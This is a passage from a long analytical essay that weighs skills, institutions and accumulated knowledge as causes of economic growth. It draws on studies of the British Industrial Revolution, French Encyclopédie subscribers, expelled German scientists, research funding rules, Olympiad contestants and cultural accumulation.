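Migration offers another way to separate the effects of skills and institutions, because migrants keep their skills when they move to a country with different institutions and more capital. Hendricks and Schoellman (2018), in *Human Capital and Development Accounting*, compared what immigrants to the United States earned before and after moving. If workers' surroundings explained the whole income gap between countries, migrants' pay should have risen by the full gap. It rose by much less, and they calculated that surroundings account for about 40% of the gap and human capital for about 60%.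 However, migrants aren't typical of the people they leave behind, and many take jobs below their qualifications. Their skills also came partly from their home countries' schools and health systems, so some of that 60% is an effect of earlier institutions.

A country's average score also doesn't show how many of its pupils are top performers, the people most likely to invent something. Hanushek and Woessmann looked separately at the share of pupils who reached a basic standard and the share who did extremely well. Having ten percentage points more pupils at the basic standard was associated with about 0.3 percentage points of extra annual growth, and having ten percentage points more top performers with about 1.3. Few countries could achieve the second increase, since top performers are scarce almost everywhere, but the result suggests that two countries with the same average score may have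 quite different prospects if one has many more top performers.

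## The British Industrial Revolution

The data linking test scores to growth begin in 1960, when the richest countries had already been growing for well over a century. That growth started in Britain in the second half of the eighteenth century, when inventors mechanised cotton spinning, improved the steam engine and found cheaper ways to make iron. People who stress talent, character or institutions all cite the Industrial Revolution as evidence for their view.

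### What has to be explained

Several earlier societies had bursts of invention. The historian Anton Howes lists Song dynasty China, the Renaissance and the Dutch Golden Age in *How Innovation Accelerated in Britain 1651-1851*, a post on his blog Capitalism's Cradle. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2025), growth in such places always levelled off. In Britain it continued and then spread abroad, and two centuries of growth is too long for one brilliant invention to explain.

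National income per person rose slowly at first, which Meisenzahl and Mokyr (2010) attribute mainly to very fast population growth, along with bad weather and war. The change is easier to see region by region. *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2020) reports that between the 1760s and the 1830s farm labourers' wages rose by 80–90% in industrialising English counties and by 15–25% in agricultural ones. Prices rose by about half, so real wages rose by roughly a quarter in the industrialising counties and fell by about a fifth in the agricultural ones.

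Britain industrialised only a few decades before France, but long before China, which did not industrialise until the twentieth century. French incomes were probably not far below British ones in 1789. France then fell about a generation behind during its revolution and the Napoleonic wars, but from 1820 to 1913 its income per person grew as fast as Britain's. Whatever explains Britain's head start over France therefore need not explain why China industrialised so much later.

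### Property and Parliament after 1688

In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament replaced King James II and took firmer control of taxes and borrowing. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that this made the government's promises believable. Lenders have little reason to trust even a sincere king if he can seize property or refuse to repay a loan. After 1688, the king needed the consent of a Parliament full of property owners to do either. North and Weingast's main evidence came from capital markets, where the government's debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697.

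But lenders could come to trust the government more without workshops becoming any safer. The economic historian Gregory Clark found no sudden fall in interest rates after 1688 and concluded that private property had been secure since at least 1600. The essay *1689 uncovering the world new institutionalism created* quotes his complaint that institutionalists were "stretching a point" when they linked the events of 1688 to an industrial revolution that began around 1760. The political scientist Gary Cox has defended 1688 as a turning point, but he emphasizes different constitutional reforms from those North and Weingast stressed.

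If Clark is right, secure property can't explain the timing. It could still have been necessary, like the wiring behind a light switch.

Other writers have proposed different explanations of how the Glorious Revolution of 1688 led to industrialization. Geoffrey Hodgson argues in *1688 and All That* (2016) that the new financial system led to reforms of landed property, so that owners could use land as collateral and sell debts to one another. Works in Progress' *The secret cause of the industrial revolution* credits 1688 with removing old powers to veto development. This is nearly the opposite of making property more secure, since a landowner's property is more secure when he can stop a canal from crossing his fields.

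I find the veto argument the more promising of the two, because it leads to something measurable.

Turnpike trusts and canal companies needed Acts of Parliament. Between 1750 and 1770 trusts took over 10,000 miles of road, and by 1830 canal builders had added 2,600 miles of waterway. Road freight charges fell by around 40% between 1750 and 1820. Cheaper transport let districts with poor soil buy food from elsewhere and specialise in manufacturing, and several of those districts were among the first to industrialise.

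### Dear labour and cheap coal

The economic historian Robert Allen thinks machines appeared in Britain because labour there was expensive relative to capital and fuel, which gave people a reason to invent and adopt labour-saving machines (summarised in Humphries and Schneider, 2016, *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*).

Suppose a spinning machine costs £10 a year to own and run and saves 300 days of hand spinning. If spinners earn 9 pence a day (with 240 pence to the pound), the machine saves £11.25 and is worth buying. If they earn 6 pence, it saves only £7.50 and is not worth buying. Inventors in the low-wage country may be just as clever, but they have no reason to develop such a machine.

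Kelly and colleagues object that English workers were taller, stronger and better fed than French ones and did more work in a day. If the spinner on 9 pence a day produces 50% more per day than the one on 6 pence, she needs 200 days rather than 300 to make the same yarn, and the machine saves £7.50 in both countries. Allen's argument therefore depends on the cost of a given amount of work, which can't be determined from daily wages alone.

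Historians also dispute the wage figures. Judy Stephenson found that many of the recorded rates for London building workers were what contractors charged their customers, and that the men received perhaps 20–30% less. Humphries and Schneider studied hand spinners, mostly women and children, because the first cotton machines replaced their work. They found that spinning was badly paid and that wages had not risen much before the machines arrived. Allen rejects their reading of the records. If they are right, his theory fails for cotton spinning, which is central to it.

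Coal is a more plausible cause of the Industrial Revolution than high wages. Kelly and colleagues argue that it mattered for its heat. Cheap heat had supported metalworking in Birmingham, Sheffield and the Liverpool area since at least the sixteenth century, and machine builders later needed the metalworkers' skills. Steam power doesn't explain coal's importance, because in 1800 steam supplied only about 20% of Britain's industrial power, while water supplied about 70%. Steam-powered machines spun at most a quarter of Lancashire's cotton that year, and steam didn't overtake water as a source of industrial power until around 1830.

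### Skilled mechanics

Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning frame, with its meshing rollers and gears, was too intricate for a village carpenter to build. Arkwright built it with the watchmaker John Kay, and an instrument maker lent them a smith and a watch-tool maker to make the heavier parts. French inventors often lacked such help. Around 1750 Jacques de Vaucanson invented a lathe with a slide rest, which holds the cutting tool steady, but nobody in France developed it further. The better-known British and American versions came some forty years later.

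Kelly and colleagues tested the importance of skilled workers by comparing the share of men who worked in textiles in 1831 across England's 41 counties. They measured each county's supply of skill by counting the mechanics and toolmakers in the 1851 census who were born there and were aged 60 or over, since most of these men would have begun their apprenticeships in the late 1790s. This measure, together with wages in the 1760s and access to markets, accounted for about 70% of the variation in textile employment between counties. A county with 10% more skilled men had roughly 20% more of its workforce in textiles, while one with 10% higher wages had over 40% less. Literacy, local banks and nearness to coal explained little more of the variation.

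But cotton mills were already spreading by the late 1790s, so they may have attracted or trained the mechanics. To address this, Kelly and colleagues used the price of a watchmaking apprenticeship in the mid-eighteenth century as an instrumental variable, as Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson did with settler deaths. Apprenticeships should have been cheap where many metalworkers offered them. The estimates hardly changed. The method would mislead if cheap apprenticeships were correlated with something else that attracted mills, and 41 counties are too few to rule out many possibilities. It is reassuring that skill and low wages explained little about where shoemaking, food processing and other trades whose technology was not changing were located.

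Allen compared wages in Britain with those in other countries, so the wage result does not refute his argument. A mill owner in a high-wage country still has good reason to build in the county where wages are lowest. The evidence on spinners' pay is a more direct challenge to Allen.

### Useful knowledge and the habit of improvement

Mechanics can build and refine machines, but a society also needs a supply of new ideas for them to work on. Joel Mokyr argues that eighteenth-century Europe had such a supply because people increasingly knew why techniques worked, not just that they did. A dyer who understands the chemistry of a recipe can guess what to try next, which is hard for one who found the recipe by luck. Scholars published their findings and wrote to one another across borders, and manufacturers could learn from these scholars by joining scientific societies. Mokyr calls this the Industrial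 Enlightenment.

Formal science was not enough. Kelly and colleagues point out that France had the best theorists of machinery in the late eighteenth century, and that Gaspard de Prony's 1790 textbook explained steam engines better than anything in English. In *Knowledge, Human Capital and Economic Development*, Zorina Khan found few scientists, engineers or technicians among Britain's great inventors until very late in the nineteenth century. Most of the inventors had common skills and a talent for business. Deirdre McCloskey goes further in *The Cause was Not Science* and credits the new dignity and liberty that society gave to ordinary people in trade.

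These findings are evidence against the idea that laboratories produced the first factories. They are weaker evidence against Mokyr's broader notion of useful knowledge, which includes measurement, experiment and reading about other people's machines. In *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution*, Meisenzahl and Mokyr (2011) studied 759 mechanics and engineers who adapted and improved major inventions. More than half belonged to scientific societies or published on their work. In his 2019 Keynes Lecture, *'The Holy Land of Industrialism'*, Mokyr himself stressed the quality of Britain's engineers, instrument makers and millwrights.

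Howes thinks the missing ingredient was an "improving mentality", the habit of seeing room for improvement everywhere. He studied the lives of 677 British innovators and found that nearly all of them began to innovate after meeting other inventors. They often did so in a different field from the person who had inspired them. The cabinet-maker Joseph Bramah, for example, watched his employers improve toilets and went on to invent locks and hydraulic presses. Howes concludes that people passed on this mentality more than any particular technique. Over 80% of his innovators also tried to spread innovation by publishing, lecturing, funding or advising. About 40% held patents, but they very rarely sued anyone for infringement.

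According to Thoughts in Between, over 80% of a later and larger sample of more than 1,500 inventors had earlier contact with another inventor. The strength of this link depends on how many similar people who never invented anything had also met an inventor. If 40% of them had, people who had met an inventor were six times as likely to become one as people who hadn't; if 75% had, they were only about a third more likely. Howes has no such comparison group, and people who were already curious may have sought out inventors. He also acknowledges that he can't explain why Britain was unique by studying Britain alone.

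*Is Innovation in Human Nature?* argues that people often fail to innovate because it never occurs to them, an explanation missing from theories based on incentives. One of its examples is the flying shuttle of 1733, which let a weaver work faster using little more than wood and string. Weavers had had those materials, and a reason to save time, for thousands of years.

In 2025 Mokyr received half of the Nobel memorial prize in economics for identifying the conditions for sustained growth through technological progress. Philippe Aghion, one of the economists behind the study of Finnish inventors, and Peter Howitt shared the other half for their theory of *creative destruction*. In their 1992 model, each better product drives out an older one, so those who lose from progress have a reason to block it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences noted that growth can stop if established firms and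 interest groups succeed in blocking innovation. This leaves a large role for institutions even if new knowledge drives growth.

### Subscribers to the *Encyclopédie*

A small, highly educated group may have mattered to early industrialisation even where average education was low. Historians long believed that education contributed little, because Britain's schools were poor and Scandinavia fell behind despite being fully literate by 1800. Economists call the knowledge and skill of a population's most educated few *upper-tail human capital*. Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2015), in *Human Capital and Industrialization*, found a way to measure it in eighteenth-century France.

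Squicciarini and Voigtländer used a publisher's secret list of sales of the *Encyclopédie*, in which Denis Diderot and Jean d'Alembert set out to cover all human knowledge. About half of its thousands of plates showed manufacturing. The list covers a cheaper edition of 1777–79, which still cost about 26 weeks of a carpenter's wages. French booksellers sold 7,081 sets. Of the 193 French cities with known populations in 1750, 85 had subscribers, and the rate ranged from 0.5 per 1,000 inhabitants in Strasbourg to 16.3 in Valence. Places with many subscribers were no more literate than others, so Squicciarini and Voigtländer could distinguish the role of the elite from that of average literacy.

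Between 1750 and 1850, cities with subscribers typically grew by about 67% and those without by about 30%. Big cities were more likely to have at least one subscriber, but cities with subscribers still grew faster than those without when size and location were similar. Growth was also higher where there were more subscribers per head. A city at the 75th percentile on this measure, among cities with any subscribers, would have ended up about 35% larger than a similar city with none. Between 1700 and 1750, before French industry took off, there was no clear relationship between subscribers and city growth.

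Literacy showed a different pattern. The table also includes soldiers' heights, which economic historians use as a rough guide to living standards. For the last three rows, the right-hand column refers to school attendance in 1837.

| Outcome | Where there were more subscribers | Where literacy or schooling was higher |
|---|---|---|
| City growth, 1750–1850 | Faster | No faster |
| Soldiers' height before 1750 | No clear difference | Taller |
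| Soldiers' height, 1819–26 | Taller | Taller |
| Industrial wages, 1852 | Higher | Higher |
| Farm wages, 1852 | No clear difference | Higher |
| Disposable income, 1864 | Higher | Higher |

Squicciarini and Voigtländer argue that literate workers get more out of whatever technology they have, while a knowledgeable elite brings in new technology. Places with literate workers were therefore richer both before and after industrialisation, but only places with a large elite grew faster once there was a lot of new technology to adopt.

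A survey of more than 14,000 French firms from 1839–47 supports this. Squicciarini and Voigtländer used British patents to divide industries into innovative and traditional ones, and measured productivity by wages. In traditional industries, wages were 2–8% higher in districts near the top for subscriptions than in districts with no subscribers. In innovative industries, they were higher by a further 10–14%.

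Squicciarini and Voigtländer treat subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie* as a sign of where these elites already lived, rather than as their cause. This edition came out well after 1750, so early industrial growth might have produced the subscribers, but the 22 cities that had scientific societies before 1750 also grew faster afterwards. Places with more Huguenots in 1670 had more subscribers a century later, so this Protestant minority, which the state barred from many careers, seems to have been one source of the elite.

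Wealth is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, since subscribers could afford both expensive books and machines. Total book sales didn't predict growth, and the number of noble families, a rough measure of local wealth, predicted it only where there were also many subscribers. This suggests wealth and knowledge were complements, though counting nobles misses rich merchants.

The result for literacy is less certain than the one for subscribers. The literacy figures show how many men could sign their wedding certificates in each department (a French county), not in each city. Real effects tend to be harder to detect in such crude data. The figures did predict soldiers' heights, so they are of some use, but a better measure might have shown some effect on growth.

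Subscriptions also don't show which quality of the elite mattered. Buying 36 volumes on science, crafts and philosophy took curiosity, education and money, and probably some ability. In Besançon, the only city with a surviving subscriber list, 39% of the 137 subscribers were nobles, many of them army officers, and only 17% were professionals, merchants or manufacturers. The study is strong evidence that a small group can matter more for growth than the average, but it doesn't measure how much of that group's influence came from raw intelligence.

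### James Watt's engine

Inventors had to combine these ingredients, and James Watt's career shows the order in which he needed them. In the early 1760s Watt, an instrument maker at Glasgow University, was repairing a model of Thomas Newcomen's steam engine when he noticed how much steam it wasted. The engine cooled its cylinder at every stroke to condense the steam, then had to reheat the cylinder. In 1765 Watt realised that the steam could condense in a separate vessel while the cylinder stayed hot.

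Devising the separate condenser took James Watt exceptional reasoning and about two years, and getting engines into commercial use took another eleven. He built an experimental engine in 1768 and patented the idea in 1769, but the cylinder fitted badly and leaked. He persisted, working as a surveyor for much of the time to earn a living, but effort couldn't make up for poor metalwork. When his first backer, John Roebuck, asked about the main obstacle, Watt replied that it was "always smith-work".

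Roebuck went bankrupt, and the Birmingham manufacturer Matthew Boulton took over his share. In 1774 Watt moved to Boulton's works, where he had far better craftsmen, and the ironmaster John Wilkinson supplied accurately bored cylinders. Similarly, around 1712 Newcomen couldn't get his engine's valves right until he worked near Birmingham. Employees of Watt and Boulton also made their own improvements. For example, John Southern invented a device that drew a graph of the work an engine did in each cycle.

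Watt's patent at first helped the development of the steam engine and later hindered it. The patent would have expired in 1783, before Boulton could expect to recover his money, so in 1775 Parliament extended it to 1800. Boulton and Watt then charged heavy royalties and sued competitors. Howes describes Watt as unusual among British innovators for defending his patents so aggressively. Richard Trevithick and others developed high-pressure engines soon after the patent expired.

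Of the two rules for combining causes, the one in which the scarcest input sets the limit seems to fit Watt's early years better. Between 1768 and 1774, being twice as clever would probably have gained him little, because the bottleneck was skilled metalwork. Once he had good cylinders, his ability became valuable again, and he added the double-acting engine and, in 1788, a governor that kept its speed steady. Because he persisted, he was still available when the bottleneck disappeared. This does not prove that Britain needed Watt in particular, since others were also trying to improve steam engines and inventors often arrive at the same idea independently.

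### Which explanations conflict and which combine

Some of these accounts contradict each other. If spinning was cheap, high wages didn't cause its mechanisation, and if property was already secure in 1600, the Revolution of 1688 didn't secure it. Howes accepts that incentives matter, but his claim that people rarely think of innovating contradicts any theory in which good incentives are enough to produce innovation.

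Most of the other explanations fit together. Parliament authorised roads and canals, which let coal districts specialise in metalwork. That work trained mechanics who could build what inventors designed. Inventors learned from books, societies and one another. Walker Hanlon adds that the rise of the engineering profession changed how people did inventive work and made it a regular occupation. A failure at any step could have slowed all the later ones, so dividing the credit among these causes is as hard as it was in the case of smoking and drinking.

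The two best statistical studies can't show how much institutions contributed, because each compares places with similar institutions. England's counties shared a Parliament and patent law, and French cities had much the same government. In France, the link between subscribers and growth held both before and after 1800, despite the political upheaval in between, which suggests that knowledge elites were useful under more than one regime, though not necessarily under every regime.

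Comparisons between Britain and France are rarer and less conclusive. Hallmann, Hanlon and Rosenberger (2026) still consider the cause of Britain's lead an open question with many proposed explanations. Using patents from both countries, they argue that British inventors happened to work more in technologies that helped other inventors, such as steam engines and machine tools. If they are right, part of Britain's lead came from what its inventors worked on, and two countries with equally able inventors could have grown at different rates.

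None of these explanations requires British people to have become more intelligent in the eighteenth century. Changes in knowledge, skill, attitudes and rules explain the timing more easily than a change in intelligence would. But all the explanations depend on a minority of very capable people who could use those changes. Because every country had some such people, the comparisons between countries can't show how much difference more of them would have made.

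## Natural experiments in science: expelled scholars, funding rules and missed talent

Nobody can rerun the 1760s without James Watt, or with Watt but without Matthew Boulton, to see how much each man mattered. But governments, wars and accidents have sometimes removed one input to science while leaving the others roughly unchanged. These are *natural experiments*, events outside the researcher's control that change one cause for some people or places but not for similar ones. Researchers usually compare how much each group's output changed. If an affected group's papers fall from 10 a year to 7 while a similar group's rise from 10 to 11, the estimated loss is 4 papers a year, because the affected group would presumably have published 11 too.

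### Lost scientists and lost laboratories

On 7 April 1933, 67 days after taking power, the Nazi government passed a law that forced Jewish civil servants out of their jobs. Professors at German universities were civil servants, so more than 1,200 Jewish academics lost their posts, however eminent they were. During the Second World War, Allied bombs destroyed many university buildings. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) used the two events to estimate how much people and facilities each contributed to research.

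When a department lost 10% of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run and remained lower in the long run. Losing 10% of its facilities cut output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department later recovered.

*German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) summarises related work by Waldinger that suggests why hiring new scientists didn't help departments recover in the way that putting up new buildings did. The colleagues who stayed did not become less productive, but the departments hired weaker scientists afterwards. Good scientists seem to attract other good scientists, or at least to recognise them.

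The result is evidence that people were harder to replace than buildings, but it doesn't isolate the effect of raw intelligence, because a dismissed professor also took away knowledge, contacts and reputation. The cost of supplying a tenth of a department's scientists may also differ from the cost of supplying a tenth of its buildings. And physicists in the 1930s had no equipment as expensive as a modern particle accelerator.

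*The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production* (Baruffaldi and Gaessler, 2026), a newer study of the same design, complicates the contrast between people and physical capital. It covers about 100 accidents, crimes, malfunctions and natural disasters that damaged laboratories in Europe and North America, and matches 244 affected laboratory heads with 244 similar scientists elsewhere. The affected scientists published 16% fewer papers on average and showed no sign of recovery 20 years later.

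The lasting harm came from losing things the scientists had made themselves. In 2002, for example, a fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz destroyed genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop. Scientists who lost only equipment they could buy again suffered for two years at most. This fits Waldinger's finding fairly well, since a department can buy new equipment and replace a scientist whose own work never recovers. It also suggests that scientists are hard to replace partly because of what their past persistence produced, which may include physical materials such as genetic strains.

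Scientists in older laboratories often recovered by changing topic, which is some evidence that accumulated work can also keep people in a subject after it has stopped producing much. But these scientists tended to be more senior, and may have recovered because they had more resources or better collaborators.

### Émigré chemists in America

Some of the scholars Germany expelled continued their work abroad. Of 535 chemists teaching at German and Austrian universities, 93 lost their posts between 1933 and 1941, and 26 of those found professional work in the United States. Moser and colleagues asked whether American inventors patented more in the émigrés' fields as a result.

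"German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention" examines 166 categories of invention in which German or Austrian academic chemists had held American patents. The émigrés had patents in 60 of these categories. The comparison group was the remaining 106, where only other German-speaking chemists had patents. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' categories relative to the others.

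This comparison would exaggerate the émigrés' influence if they had moved into fields that were about to boom, and understate it if prejudice had kept them out of such fields. The chemical firm DuPont, for example, turned away Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish. Moser and colleagues therefore used the fields in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933 as an instrumental variable, because those choices couldn't have depended on later prospects in America. This raised the estimate to 71%. But the estimated effects fell noticeably when the researchers accounted for each field's earlier trend, so some of the émigrés' fields may already have been growing faster.

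The extra patents came from inventors new to these fields, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 categories. Inventors already working in the fields did not become more productive, and the émigrés' own inventions accounted for almost none of the increase. Even at their peak, the émigrés together received only about ten American patents a year, in a dataset of nearly 1.4 million. People who had invented alongside an émigré were still patenting in the field in the 1950s, and so were those people's other co-inventors.

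The 31% probably reflects the arrival of a whole community of trained people, not just the 26 professors. More than 133,000 German Jewish refugees had reached the United States by 1944, including about 2,400 academics, and younger chemists among them worked in the same fields as the professors. The result is still good evidence that capable people can raise output mainly by drawing others into a subject, an effect that would not have shown up in any test of the émigrés' own ability or productivity.

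### What happens after a star scientist dies

Early deaths provide a more recent test of how replaceable individuals are. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied 112 leading academics who died unexpectedly. Their co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines how an eminent scientist's death affects others in the field as well as co-authors. It compares the narrow subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, while still active in research, with similar subfields whose stars survived.

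| Papers published in the subfield | Change after the star's death |
|---|---|
| By the star's former collaborators | −20.7% |
| By everyone else | +8.6% |
| By everyone else, among the most-cited 1% of papers | about +38% |
| Total | +5.2%, not clearly different from zero |

Scientists who had been working in other fields wrote most of the extra papers, which drew on different earlier research. Within about five years, these papers had made up for the collaborators' lost output.

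Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars had kept outsiders away by controlling grants or journals. They think outsiders preferred not to challenge a leading figure. After the death, though, fewer newcomers arrived where the star's close collaborators could limit access to funding or publication. A brilliant scientist can therefore help the people around her and still keep a field on one approach for too long. The rules for allocating money and journal space also affect how easily others can try something else.

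The newcomers' papers weren't necessarily a net gain for science, because some of these researchers would have done good work in the fields they left. The pattern may also be particular to biomedicine, where most researchers work in small, fairly separate subfields. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying it to pure mathematics or particle physics.

### Funding rules that tolerate failure

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH, the main American funder of medical research, to pay for three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it would almost certainly fail. He spent most of the money on it anyway. It worked within four years, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for it. By his own account, he would have lost his NIH funding if he hadn't had strong results by the renewal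 date.

Capecchi's story can be read as a triumph of persistence. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) asked whether different funding rules would make such gambles more common. They compared NIH grants with appointments from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private research charity.

A standard NIH grant pays for a specified project, usually for three to five years, and reviewers are unforgiving if it fails. HHMI chooses people instead of projects, typically funds them for two five-year terms, and lets them change direction. Scientists it drops get two more years of funding while they look for another source. The first review is lenient. About 16% of scientists lost their appointment at that stage, and how much they had achieved made no clear difference. At the second review, 28% lost it, and achievement did affect the outcome.

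HHMI appoints scientists who are already outstanding, so comparing them with average NIH grantees would prove little. Azoulay and colleagues also had no list of narrowly rejected candidates, so they started with 73 scientists appointed between 1993 and 1995 and, for comparison, 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes who worked in similar fields but depended on ordinary grants. They used each person's earlier publications, funding, career age, sex and type of laboratory to estimate the chance that HHMI would appoint them. After dropping people with no good counterpart in the other group, they had 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prize winners.

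They then gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled HHMI appointees, counting each in proportion to *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), where *p* is the person's estimated probability of appointment. A prize winner with a 50% chance counted four times as much as one with a 20% chance, since 0.5 ÷ 0.5 is 1 and 0.2 ÷ 0.8 is 0.25. Finally, they compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments. This removes the effect of any lasting difference between the groups, such as greater conscientiousness, as long as that effect stays constant.

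HHMI appointment raised the number of papers by 39%, the number among the most-cited 5% by 55%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 97%. The two groups performed similarly for the first three years, and HHMI scientists pulled ahead only after four or five. Many NIH grantees would have faced a renewal decision before then.

That delay is the best reason to think the study is about persistence as well as money. A determined scientist whose grant ends after three poor years may have to give up, while one with secure funding can carry on. But HHMI scientists also changed their research topics more than the prize winners did, so the long appointments seem to have helped them persist with an ambitious goal while giving up on approaches that failed.

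Azoulay and colleagues also report that HHMI scientists published 35% more "flops", meaning papers cited less than anything they had written before. They take this as a sign that the scientists took more risks, which would be hard to explain if HHMI had merely picked people who were about to succeed. But the scientists also published about 39% more papers overall, so flops probably made up about the same share of their work as before. The change in topics is better evidence that they explored more.

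HHMI's generous budgets are a more serious problem for the interpretation. Its scientists did not publish more papers per dollar than NIH-funded researchers, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the rules. The selection committee may also have seen promise that earlier publications did not reveal, and talented students may have preferred to join HHMI laboratories. The study is careful, but HHMI did not appoint people at random, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from an unexpected change in the rules. It is also unclear whether the same rules would work as well for thousands of less exceptional scientists.

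### Olympiad contestants with equal scores

The International Mathematical Olympiad comes close to measuring ability on the same scale in very different countries. Each country sends up to six secondary-school students, who all attempt the same six unfamiliar problems for a maximum of 42 points. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000, whatever they did afterwards.

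Each extra point predicted a 1-percentage-point higher chance of earning a doctorate in mathematics, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. It also predicted a 0.03-percentage-point higher chance of winning a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. That increase is tiny, but only about 0.2% of contestants ever won the medal. Points on the hardest problems were the strongest predictors. Contestants are already among the best young mathematicians in their countries, so these results are further evidence against the threshold hypothesis.

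International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallists who went on to a doctorate were about 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal as people with doctorates from the ten top-ranked mathematics departments. The ratio is unreliable because so few people win, but the difference is too large to dismiss. Olympiad scores don't measure raw intelligence alone. Agarwal and Gaule define talent as problem-solving capacity in the teenage years, and leave open how much of it comes from practice.

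Contestants from poor countries later produced much less mathematics than those from rich countries with the same scores. Among contestants with the same score in the same year, those from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to earn a mathematics doctorate than those from high-income countries, and about half as likely to earn one from a top department. Agarwal and Gaule also report 34% fewer publications and 56% fewer citations for the low-income group, but they read these percentages directly from differences in logarithms, which overstates large gaps. Converted properly, the gaps are about 29% and 43%, which is still large.

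Poor universities and the need to earn money quickly are plausible causes, but the study can't confirm them. Contestants from poorer countries might have trained harder to reach the same score, or cared less about mathematics than about the opportunities a medal brings. They might also have done valuable work elsewhere, although medallists from poorer countries were no more likely to turn up in other academic subjects or visible industry jobs.

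Agarwal and Gaule calculate that if contestants from low- and middle-income countries had published at the same rate as those from high-income countries, the whole group would have produced about 10% more papers. This estimate leaves out everyone who never had the chance to compete. High-income countries have about 15% of the world's people but supplied 48% of the contestants and 64% of the gold medallists.

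Even a well-run search would miss many future leaders. In *Finding Young Einsteins*, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024) found that medallists from Olympiads in several sciences were ten times as likely to win a major science prize as undergraduates from the world's top ten universities. Yet the medallists made up only 5% of the winners, or 13% in mathematics.

### From single shocks to whole eras

Exceptional scientists are hard for their departments and collaborators to replace, and equally promising people achieve much less in some settings than in others. These facts alone don't establish broader claims about history, such as that an entire age would have been permanently set back if it had lost a tenth of its scientists.

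But a loss to one place needn't be a loss to science. German chemistry lost 93 university teachers, while America and Britain gained 26 each. When a professor leaves for a rival university, the loss measured at the first university is real, but the world may lose little. The deaths of star scientists are a better guide to what science loses, because nobody else gains their work. After those deaths, other researchers soon published enough papers to make up for the missing ones, but we can't know whether they made the discoveries the star would have made.

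Adding talent can also have a smaller effect than removing it if other inputs are fixed. George Borjas and Kirk Doran found that American mathematicians published less after Soviet mathematicians in the same specialities emigrated to the United States following the Soviet Union's collapse, possibly because journals and universities had limited room. Moser and colleagues found that total invention grew in chemistry, where newcomers could enter the field and nothing capped the number of patents. The two studies measured different things, so they don't conflict, but they suggest that the value of extra talent depends on how easily other inputs can expand.

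These studies also can't detect causes that both groups share. Waldinger's comparison would miss any damage that Nazi rule did equally to every German department, for example by isolating them from foreign colleagues. Both groups of scientists in the HHMI study relied on universities, journals and trained assistants, which took generations to build, so comparing the groups can't show how much these contributed.

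Over long periods the inputs also tend to grow together, and their separate effects then no longer add up to the total. Suppose the output of the hypothetical inventor with 4 units of reasoning, 3 of persistence and 2 of institutional support is the product of the three, which is 24. Doubling any one input adds 24, so three perfect natural experiments, each doubling a different input, would find effects totalling 72. Doubling all three at once raises output to 192, a gain of 168. The other 96, more than half of the gain, comes from the inputs increasing together, and none of the three experiments would measure it.

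## Accumulated culture: apes, small populations and simultaneous discovery

The natural experiments in science compared people who had inherited almost the same knowledge. A chemist expelled from Berlin in 1933 and a colleague who kept his post both knew the periodic table, and neither could have worked out all of chemistry alone. Some researchers think this inherited knowledge explains most of what people have achieved. Through *cultural accumulation*, people learn from others and knowledge builds up over generations, beyond what one person could invent.

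### The collective brain

The best-known advocates of this view are the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and the psychologist Michael Muthukrishna. Their paper *Innovation in the collective brain* (2016) compares a society to a brain and argues that an invention depends no more on a particular genius than a thought depends on a particular neuron. People copy whoever seems most successful, make mistakes as they copy, and combine what they learn from different people. Most of the mistakes do harm, but people copy the few that help. Over many generations, a population can develop an excellent canoe without anyone understanding why the design works.

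On this account, inventions come from luck, recombination and small improvements. Charles Goodyear discovered how to toughen rubber when he accidentally touched some to a hot stove. He understood the accident's significance because he had already learned from a rubber company what was wrong with its product. At least 22 people had made incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan. Anton Howes's British inventors, who seem to have picked up the habit of improving things from one another, also fit the account.

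Muthukrishna and Henrich admit that they rely on examples, because nobody has examined a random set of innovations. The nearest thing to a full record comes from online programming contests, where every entrant can see and reuse the others' code. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) covers 14 years of these contests. Successful small changes to the leading entry outnumbered successful leaps by 16 to 1. This ratio counts only the number of successful changes, and a single leap may improve an entry as much as many small changes.

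*What Makes Us Smart?* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) argues that human brilliance comes from sharing information over generations, not from innate brainpower. The forum post *Limits to Learning* goes further, claiming that the difference in individual intelligence between chimpanzees and humans is "small to none" and that humans pulled ahead because they evolved to imitate. If that is right, raw intelligence had little to do with this advance, the largest of all.

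### The same tests for toddlers and apes

The main evidence about individual ability comes from Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward, judging which of two quantities was larger, or using a stick to reach something. Six were social, such as following someone's gaze or solving a problem after watching a demonstration.

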